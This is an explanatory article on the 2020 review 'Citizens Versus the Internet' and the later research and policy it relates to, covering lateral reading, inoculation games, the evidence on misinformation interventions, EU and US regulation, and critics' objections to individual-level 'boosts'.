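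To show how ignorance can help, the review gives the example of orchestras that have candidates play behind a screen, so that the jury cannot judge them by sex or appearance. It cites research suggesting that this practice helped raise the proportion of women in orchestras. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in 2019 that the underlying estimates were too noisy to support the confident claims people make about them. The example still illustrates the idea, since a juror who cannot see the candidate doesn't need to correct for a bias.

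Limited attention is a second reason to ignore things. By one estimate in the review, the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to change the subject rather than argue with critics. A reader who studies such posts carefully, even to refute them, gives them the attention they were designed to attract. Kozyreva and colleagues make a similar case for ignoring health advice from celebrities and online forums, and for not typing symptoms into a search engine.

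Knowing what to ignore is hard. A person needs some idea of what makes a source trustworthy before they can safely skip the others, and some self-control to resist a tempting headline. Kozyreva and colleagues are encouraged by evidence that laypeople, taken together, trust mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake ones. This supports their case less than it seems to, because individual errors can cancel out in an average, so a crowd can rank sources well while many of its members rank them badly. The advice to ignore some information could also excuse someone who ignores unwelcome facts. Kozyreva and colleagues say plainly that they do not want echo chambers, but they offer no simple way to tell prudent ignoring from the self-serving kind.

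In 2023 Kozyreva, Sam Wineburg, Lewandowsky and Hertwig developed the idea into "critical ignoring", the skill of choosing what to ignore and where to direct one's limited attention. People use self-nudging to keep temptations out of sight, lateral reading to decide whether a source deserves their time, and a rule of not responding to trolls. Researchers have tested parts of this as trained skills, including through lessons in lateral reading that teach students to leave a dubious page before studying it. But those tests measure how well students judge sources, not whether people who learn to ignore more end up better informed, which is the broader benefit expected of critical ignoring.

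### Simple decision aids

Lateral reading comes from a study in which Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten history professors and 25 undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The professors and students mostly stayed on the page, reading it closely and looking for signs of quality. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new tabs and looked up the organisation behind the site. They were more accurate and spent less time on the site. Lateral reading helps because a website's owners have much less control over what others write about them than over how the site looks.

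#### A three-question tree

Stanford researchers turned these habits into three questions: who is behind the information, what is the evidence, and what do other sources say? Kozyreva and colleagues arranged them as a fast-and-frugal tree, a short, ordered series of questions, any of which can settle the decision. A bad answer to any of the three means the reader should not trust or share the information.

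Take an invented post claiming that a town's tap water contains ten times the legal limit of lead:

1. **Who is behind it?** The account belongs to a residents' group. A search turns up its named organisers and several local news stories that quote them, so the reader goes on.
2. **What is the evidence?** The post links to a genuine laboratory report, but the report covers a single tap in a derelict building. This doesn't support a claim about the whole town, so the reader stops and does not share the post.
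3. **What do other sources say?** The reader would reach this question only if the report had covered, say, 50 occupied homes. They would then check whether the water company, the health authority or a newspaper had confirmed the result.

Stopping at the second question does not prove the claim false, since the town's water might still contain too much lead. The tree is cautious by design, because a post has to pass every question. Suppose that true posts pass each question 90% of the time and false posts 30% of the time, and that the answers are independent. Only 2.7% of false posts would pass all three questions, but 27% of true posts would fail at least one. A reader deciding what to share may accept losing that many true posts, but it is a more serious problem for someone deciding what to believe.

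Kozyreva and colleagues present the decision tree as a possible design and report no test of it. They note that such trees suit yes-or-no decisions but not complicated ones, and that people can fake many of the usual signs of quality. A web address ending in ".org", for example, is weak evidence that a site is reliable. Reading laterally about a source is also of little use when one already has good reason to trust it.

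#### Lessons in lateral reading

The review had little evidence from classrooms. After two 75-minute lessons, 29 students were more than twice as likely to improve their scores as not, while 38 students without the lessons were as likely to do worse as to improve. In 2022 Wineburg and colleagues published a larger test, in which ordinary teachers across an American school district gave six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more than 228 students in matched classes. The researchers did not assign students at random, but using ordinary teachers makes the result more relevant to schools.

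A meta-analysis of 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources found an average effect of g = 0.42 (g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). Lateral reading did best of the four approaches it compared. The results varied widely, though. A new study's effect would probably fall between −0.33 and 1.17, so most such courses should help, but a few could do nothing or even harm.

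#### When searching makes things worse

Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that searching online can make people more likely to believe false news. Across five experiments, they asked some participants to search for information about an article before judging it. In the first experiment, those who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. This can happen when few reliable pages cover a false story and the search turns up others that repeat it. Pasting the story's headline into the search made such results more likely.

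These findings do not refute lateral reading, because the participants had no training in it. A trained reader looks up the publisher as well as the claim, and chooses carefully among the results. But the findings are a serious problem for the short advice to "search before you share", which leaves out most of that skill.

#### Facebook's tips

Facebook's "Tips to spot false news" advised users to distrust sensational headlines, inspect web addresses and look for other reports. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) found that reading the tips lowered Americans' ratings of false headlines by almost 0.3 points on a four-point accuracy scale. Ratings of true headlines fell too, but by less, so people got better at telling the two apart. The tips also helped a well-educated online sample in India, but not people in rural areas there.

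Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found the same side effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where media-literacy tips reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The exposure studies showed that most people see far more true news than false, so even a small loss of trust in true stories can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones.

### Inoculation

Inoculation starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead the reader, followed by a weakened example of the trick and an explanation of how it works. In a 2017 experiment by John Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, participants saw an old cigarette advertisement claiming that 20,679 physicians found Lucky Strikes less irritating, and learned that this was a "fake experts" tactic. They then read about a petition against climate science with 31,000 signatories, 99% of whom had no expertise in the subject. The inoculation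 reduced the petition's influence. Since the warning example was about tobacco, participants must have recognised the technique and not just remembered a fact about the climate.

In the Bad News game, players learn by doing. They act as producers of disinformation and practise six tactics:

- impersonating people or organisations
- provoking strong emotions
- deepening divisions between groups
- spreading conspiracy theories
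- discrediting opponents
- trolling

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden (2019) compared 14,266 players' ratings of false posts before and after the game. Players rated the posts as less reliable afterwards (d = 0.52), and the drop was largest among those who had trusted the posts most at the start (d = 0.89). Some of that extra drop is probably a statistical artefact, because people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, even without a game. A smaller randomised trial with a control group found a similar overall effect (d = 0.60), so the drop in ratings was not just a result of asking people twice.

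#### Scepticism or discernment?

A drop in ratings of false news can mean two different things. In this invented example, a player rates two true and two false headlines for reliability, from 1 to 7:

| | True headlines | False headlines | Average for false headlines | Pairs in which the true headline scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 6, 4 | 5, 2 | 3.5 | 3 of 4 |
| After, if only more sceptical | 5, 3 | 4, 1 | 2.5 | 3 of 4 |
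| After, if more discerning | 6, 4 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 4 of 4 |

The average for false headlines falls by one point in both cases. Both would look like successes in a study of false headlines alone, although the merely sceptical player has learned nothing about which headlines to trust. The last column shows a better test, which is how often the true headline gets the higher rating when each true headline is paired with each false one.

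Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) applied essentially this measure, the area under the ROC curve, to data from five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling true from false, but made them more inclined to call everything false. This criticism is strong because it uses the original data and undermines the main measure behind the review's figures.

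Supporters of inoculation replied with new research. In 2024 Johannes Leder, van der Linden, Roozenbeek and others reported that adding practice exercises with feedback to Bad News improved players' discernment. In 2025 Almog Simchon, Lewandowsky, van der Linden and colleagues pooled individual data from 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation did improve discernment without making people more suspicious overall. An earlier meta-analysis put the gain in discernment at d = 0.20 and found no reliable effect on willingness to share misinformation.

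The conclusion still depends on what the experiments count as false. Many use invented posts in which only the unreliable ones contain a manipulation technique, so spotting the technique is enough to get the right answer. Gordon Pennycook, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) instead used true and false headlines, some with emotional manipulation and some without. In five studies with 7,286 people, an inoculation video helped participants spot the manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. True news can use loaded language too, as the study by Nohlen described earlier assumed, so recognising a manipulation technique is only part of judging whether a claim is true.

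#### Field trials and durability

Researchers have also tested inoculation outside the laboratory. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) describes five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. After six randomised studies with 6,464 people, the researchers ran videos as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who later answered a one-question test recognised the technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen the video. In 2025 van der Linden and colleagues reported a much larger gain on Instagram, 21 percentage points, which lasted five months. They showed a 19-second video to more than 375,000 people, but the result is based on 806 quiz answers, and people who answer a quiz may be unusually attentive. Both trials tested whether people could name a technique, which is easier than recognising a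 falsehood unprompted.

Kozyreva and colleagues warned that inoculation, like vaccination, would need updating as new tricks appeared. It also wears off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five longitudinal experiments with 11,759 people and found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effects of games faded faster. Refreshing people's memory of the lesson prolonged the effect. This suggests that people forget what they have learned, and that a single session cannot build the lasting competence that boosts are meant to provide.

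### The 2024 toolbox and what people actually share

In 2024 Kozyreva, Lewandowsky, Hertwig and colleagues published the *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, which summarises evidence from 81 papers on nine kinds of intervention. Inoculation, lateral reading and media-literacy tips develop the review's tools. The other six are accuracy prompts, debunking, friction, social norms, credibility labels for sources, and warning or fact-checking labels. The toolbox does not include self-nudging or deliberate ignorance. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024), which introduces the toolbox, calls for more research on how the interventions work across cultures and against AI-generated fakes.

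Much of the research on these tools asks people to rate headlines or say what they would share. Tests of real sharing are less encouraging. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports that earlier field studies had mostly found no change, or a very small and brief one. In one exception, Twitter users who took a quiz on spotting troll accounts retweeted less of everything for a week, so the quiz may have made them more cautious but no more discerning.

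## Policy proposals, criticism and citations

### Four places to intervene

A tool that people have to learn, and then choose to use, will miss many of those who need it. Kozyreva and colleagues therefore set their tools within a wider scheme for policy, with four "entry points":

- **Law and ethics.** Governments can set rules for handling data and for political campaigning, with penalties high enough to matter.
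- **Technology.** Platforms can remove fake accounts, show who pays for political advertisements and limit the spread of false news. Such measures depend on a company's goodwill and often come only after public pressure.
- **Education.** Schools can teach students to search for, filter and evaluate information.
- **Psychology and social science.** This is where nudges, technocognition and boosts belong.

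Work at one entry point can help at another. For instance, a legislator who knows that most people never change a default has a good reason to regulate defaults.

"Citizens Versus the Internet" (2020) describes the first entry point as badly neglected. It refers to a "regulatory vacuum" in which a platform could change its design overnight, regardless of the effect on society, and cites Facebook's decision to allow false statements in political advertisements. That description no longer fits the European Union, although it is still fairly accurate for the United States.

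### The four rules and what the law has done since

The review ends with four rules for users, each with a matching duty for policy makers:

| Rule for users | Duty for policy makers |
|---|---|
| Arrange your digital surroundings to suit your own goals | Give users real control over their settings and data, and make it easy to use |
| Learn to ignore what is misleading or unimportant | Make good information easy to tell from bad, for example by requiring clear signs of quality |
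| Make a habit of simple rules for privacy and for judging information | Work with researchers to design such rules, and pass them on to the public |
| Immunise yourself against common forms of manipulation | Monitor common types of disinformation and manipulation, and provide timely inoculations |

Several later laws overlap with these duties, but the overlap does not show that the review influenced them. The European Commission proposed the most important of them, the Digital Services Act, on 15 December 2020, the day before the review appeared.

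#### Control over settings and data

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user. These provisions address a problem described in the review, that users can't find out why one item ranks above another.

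The ban on manipulative design excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law, so cookie pop-ups and most tricks in online shops fall under those older rules.

In October 2025 an Amsterdam court applied the Act to Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed when reopened. The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice, and Meta appealed. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the Act by encouraging compulsive use. The company can respond to a preliminary finding before any decision or fine.

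The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to close gaps in consumer law, including those on dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Commission planned to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to have to follow it for some years.

The American case closest to the review's example of closing an Amazon account is the FTC's 2023 lawsuit against the company. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and had made cancelling needlessly difficult. According to the complaint, Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, for $2.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion was for refunds. It admitted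 no wrongdoing, but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. The settlement does not cover closing an Amazon account altogether. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down on procedural grounds a general American rule requiring easy cancellation.

#### Telling good information from bad

The review's boldest proposal was that governments mandate indicators of content quality. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to label posts by reliability, and any law that did would have to specify who judges reliability. European legislators have mostly required labels that show where content comes from, which is easier to establish than whether it is true.

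Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label and state who paid for them and whether they target particular groups. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided themselves and expressly agreed to share for political advertising. In response, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU. Their withdrawal protects voters from microtargeting on those platforms more completely than the law required, but small parties lose a cheap way to reach voters.

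The EU has also acted against a misleading sign of quality. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick, which had once meant that X had verified an account holder's identity. X challenged the decision in court. In January 2025, Meta had announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users.

#### Simple rules for everyone

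Illinois, New Jersey and California have passed laws since 2020 to bring media literacy into schools, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 expanded the media-literacy responsibilities of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Promoting media literacy is the least controversial of the four duties and probably the easiest to fulfil badly, because a school can hold lessons without teaching lateral reading or any other method that researchers have tested.

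#### Monitoring and inoculation

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services endanger elections or public debate, and to reduce the risks they find. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study those risks. The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the review cites as an example of ethical guidance, became a formal code of conduct under the Act in July 2025. Joining is still voluntary, and X left in 2023.

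Some governments have set up agencies to monitor foreign manipulation, such as Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022. In 2025, however, the United States closed the State Department office that did similar work. Monitoring therefore has more legal backing than inoculation, which the Act does not require anyone to provide.

### Are boosts simply education?

The journal published "Citizens Versus the Internet" with a commentary by Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University who studies how people learn true and false information. Fazio doubted that there are clear boundaries between nudges, boosts and technocognition, and suggested that boosts might be a form of education. She preferred to see psychology as a way to improve every type of intervention rather than as the source of a separate type.

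This dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because designers who treat a boost as a lesson can draw on decades of research into how people learn. Fazio's example was spacing, the finding that people remember material better when they meet it several times over a longer period. Later evidence that the effects of inoculation fade, and that reminders prolong them, supports her point. She also favoured tips people can apply quickly while scrolling, and thought many small, imperfect changes could add up.

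The 2024 *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, which Fazio co-wrote with the review's three authors and many others, is partly in line with her position. Its categories are nudges, refutation strategies, and "boosts and educational interventions", with technocognition no longer included, and an intervention can belong to more than one.

Other researchers have also had trouble separating the categories. *Psychological interventions countering misinformation in social media*, a scoping review (a survey of what researchers have studied), sorts 15 types of intervention into Kozyreva and colleagues' three categories. It classifies fact-checking as a boost but correction as a nudge, although both can consist of telling people that a claim is false. The toolbox puts debunking under refutation instead.

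In *Nudge versus Boost*, the philosophers Sims and Müller (2018) had already questioned whether the distinction between nudges and boosts matters morally. They argued that there is no non-circular way to draw it that makes boosts more acceptable just because they are boosts. An intervention that is open, optional and useful is acceptable for those reasons, whether it is called a nudge or a boost. This weakens the argument that boosts are the least paternalistic option, but does not affect the evidence on whether a given tool works.

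### Does helping individuals weaken the case for reform?

The most serious criticism comes from Chater and Loewenstein (2022), two behavioural scientists whose own policy work had mostly favoured individual solutions. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, they distinguish between treating a problem as a matter of individual behaviour (the i-frame) and treating it as a matter of the rules and institutions people live under (the s-frame). They now think that i-frame work has unintentionally helped companies that would rather discuss their customers' weaknesses than face regulation.

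They offer some direct evidence. In experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, people who learned about a possible nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax. The reason seems to have been false hope about the nudge, because support for the tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. In a study in Japan, households that were asked to report the steps they had taken to save energy were less supportive of a carbon tax than households that were not asked. A meta-analysis found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for environmental policy.

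All of this evidence concerns energy and the environment, so it does not show that a lesson in lateral reading makes people less willing to regulate YouTube, though it could. Individual measures also have a less visible drawback, according to Chater and Loewenstein, because they take up money, political attention and researchers' time. They are also easier to test than laws, since a researcher can show an inoculation video to half of a class but can rarely try out a new law on half of a country. The measures with the best experimental evidence are therefore not necessarily the most effective.

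Kozyreva and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance. They wrote that their tools would probably help only some users and that any solution would also need regulators and educators. If the carbon-tax experiments are a guide, being open about a tool's limits should reduce the harm. But these caveats appear on the last pages of a 54-page article, and a student who sees only a poster with three tips won't read them.

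The authors' later work makes the same point. According to the toolbox paper, system-level measures "may be particularly effective and long-lasting", and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development acknowledges that the toolbox leaves out distorting algorithms and the economic incentives behind sensational content. *Moving from nudging to boosting* cites the 2020 review in a passage criticising nudges for letting governments treat social problems as failures of individual judgement. Boosts can let governments do the same. The paper notes that knowing about ventilation is useless in a building whose windows don't open, and much the same applies to a user who wants a healthier feed on a platform that doesn't offer one.

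In its consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association accepts that system-level measures might work better than individual tools. But it notes that individual tools pose less of a threat to free expression and depend less on the cooperation of technology companies.

#### What Herzog and Hertwig concede

Herzog and Hertwig accept much of Chater and Loewenstein's criticism. They cite credit card companies that campaigned for financial literacy lessons, which critics saw as a way to avoid regulation. But they argue that competent citizens are a first line of response while slower reforms take effect, and that skills can make other policies work better. For example, a tax incentive for saving is more useful to people who understand it.

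They also concede that boosts may widen inequality. People must be able to understand a boost and motivated enough to use it, so boosts may not help those who are less educated or worse off. They call this "a serious risk", whose size depends on how demanding the boost is. Facebook's tips, which helped educated Indians online but not people in rural areas, fit this worry. Herzog and Hertwig respond that nudges have a similar problem, since opting out of a default also takes some knowledge and effort. That is a fair point, but a ban on hidden defaults protects people even if they lack that knowledge and make no effort.

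### The exchange with Luc Bovens

In *The ethics of boost*, a response to *Moving from nudging to boosting*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) summarized the difference by saying that nudges take people as they are, while boosts take people as they might be. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) objected in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, published in the same journal, that people are already more capable than the research on errors suggests, and that their ability to improve is part of what they are like.

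Their sharpest disagreement concerned breast cancer screening. Bovens pointed out that a graphic showing the benefits of screening in numbers may lead fewer women to attend, so better understanding could work against public health. Hertwig and colleagues replied that the graphic was incomplete because it left out false alarms, which have harms of their own. Adding them would probably lower attendance further, so the reply strengthens Bovens's prediction. The underlying disagreement is about whether lower attendance would be a failure. Boosting can be the wrong policy if the goal is high attendance, but if the goal is for each woman to decide according to her own values, it can succeed even when attendance falls.

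Bovens also thought the argument for boosting gave too little attention to measures such as seatbelt laws and tobacco taxes. Hertwig and colleagues denied this, citing the 2020 review as evidence that they had always presented boosting as one policy tool among several. They added that laws restraining companies "don't just happen; they are fought for", so reform depends partly on capable citizens.

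Finally, Bovens questioned whether building better people leads to better societies. Hertwig and colleagues called it strange to have to defend something so obvious, given what education has done for prosperity. But the benefits of years of schooling are poor evidence that a 90-second video or a short list of tips will help.

### Who cites the review, and for what

"Citizens Versus the Internet" had 333 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, by the end of May 2026, according to the University of Bristol's page for the article. The page also listed 1,327 downloads of the university's copy. These are high numbers for a psychology article less than six years old, but a citation can mean anything from adopting a framework to a passing mention.

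Some of the clearest uses of the review are in its authors' own work. Herzog and Hertwig cite it on self-nudging, for further examples of digital boosts, and for its way of matching challenges with the skills and boosts that could meet them. The reply to Bovens cites it to show that boosting was never meant to stand alone. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making*, which Kozyreva and Lewandowsky wrote with Laura Smillie of the European Commission's research service, applies the review's four entry points to misinformation. In October 2020, the same service had published *Technology and Democracy*, a report whose authors included Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig. It identified four "pressure points" that closely match the review's four challenges. European officials therefore had access to these ideas before the Digital Services Act was proposed, though that doesn't show that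 they shaped the law.

Researchers outside the group have used the review's classification of interventions to organise a crowded field. The scoping review described above uses all three categories. *Interventions to combat misinformation*, a chapter in a book by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, cites the review for the broader division between system-level and individual-level measures, and has a section on boosting. The chapter is only partly independent of the group, because van der Linden also co-wrote the toolbox. The toolbox had authors from 25 institutions, including so many of the field's leading researchers that few prominent outsiders remain.

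Terms used in the review also appear in work that does not cite it. *From emergence to amplification*, a paper on health misinformation, lists inoculation, critical thinking and media literacy under "boosting", but takes this grouping from Roozenbeek and colleagues. The term "boosting" is older than the review, so its spread is not a good measure of the review's influence.

The framework most needs updating for artificial intelligence. Herzog and Hertwig list language models and deepfakes among the problems that boosting has yet to address, and ask how it could help people deal with them. A persuasive chatbot fits easily into the review's categories, but the review's tools were designed for messages that stay the same while the reader checks them.
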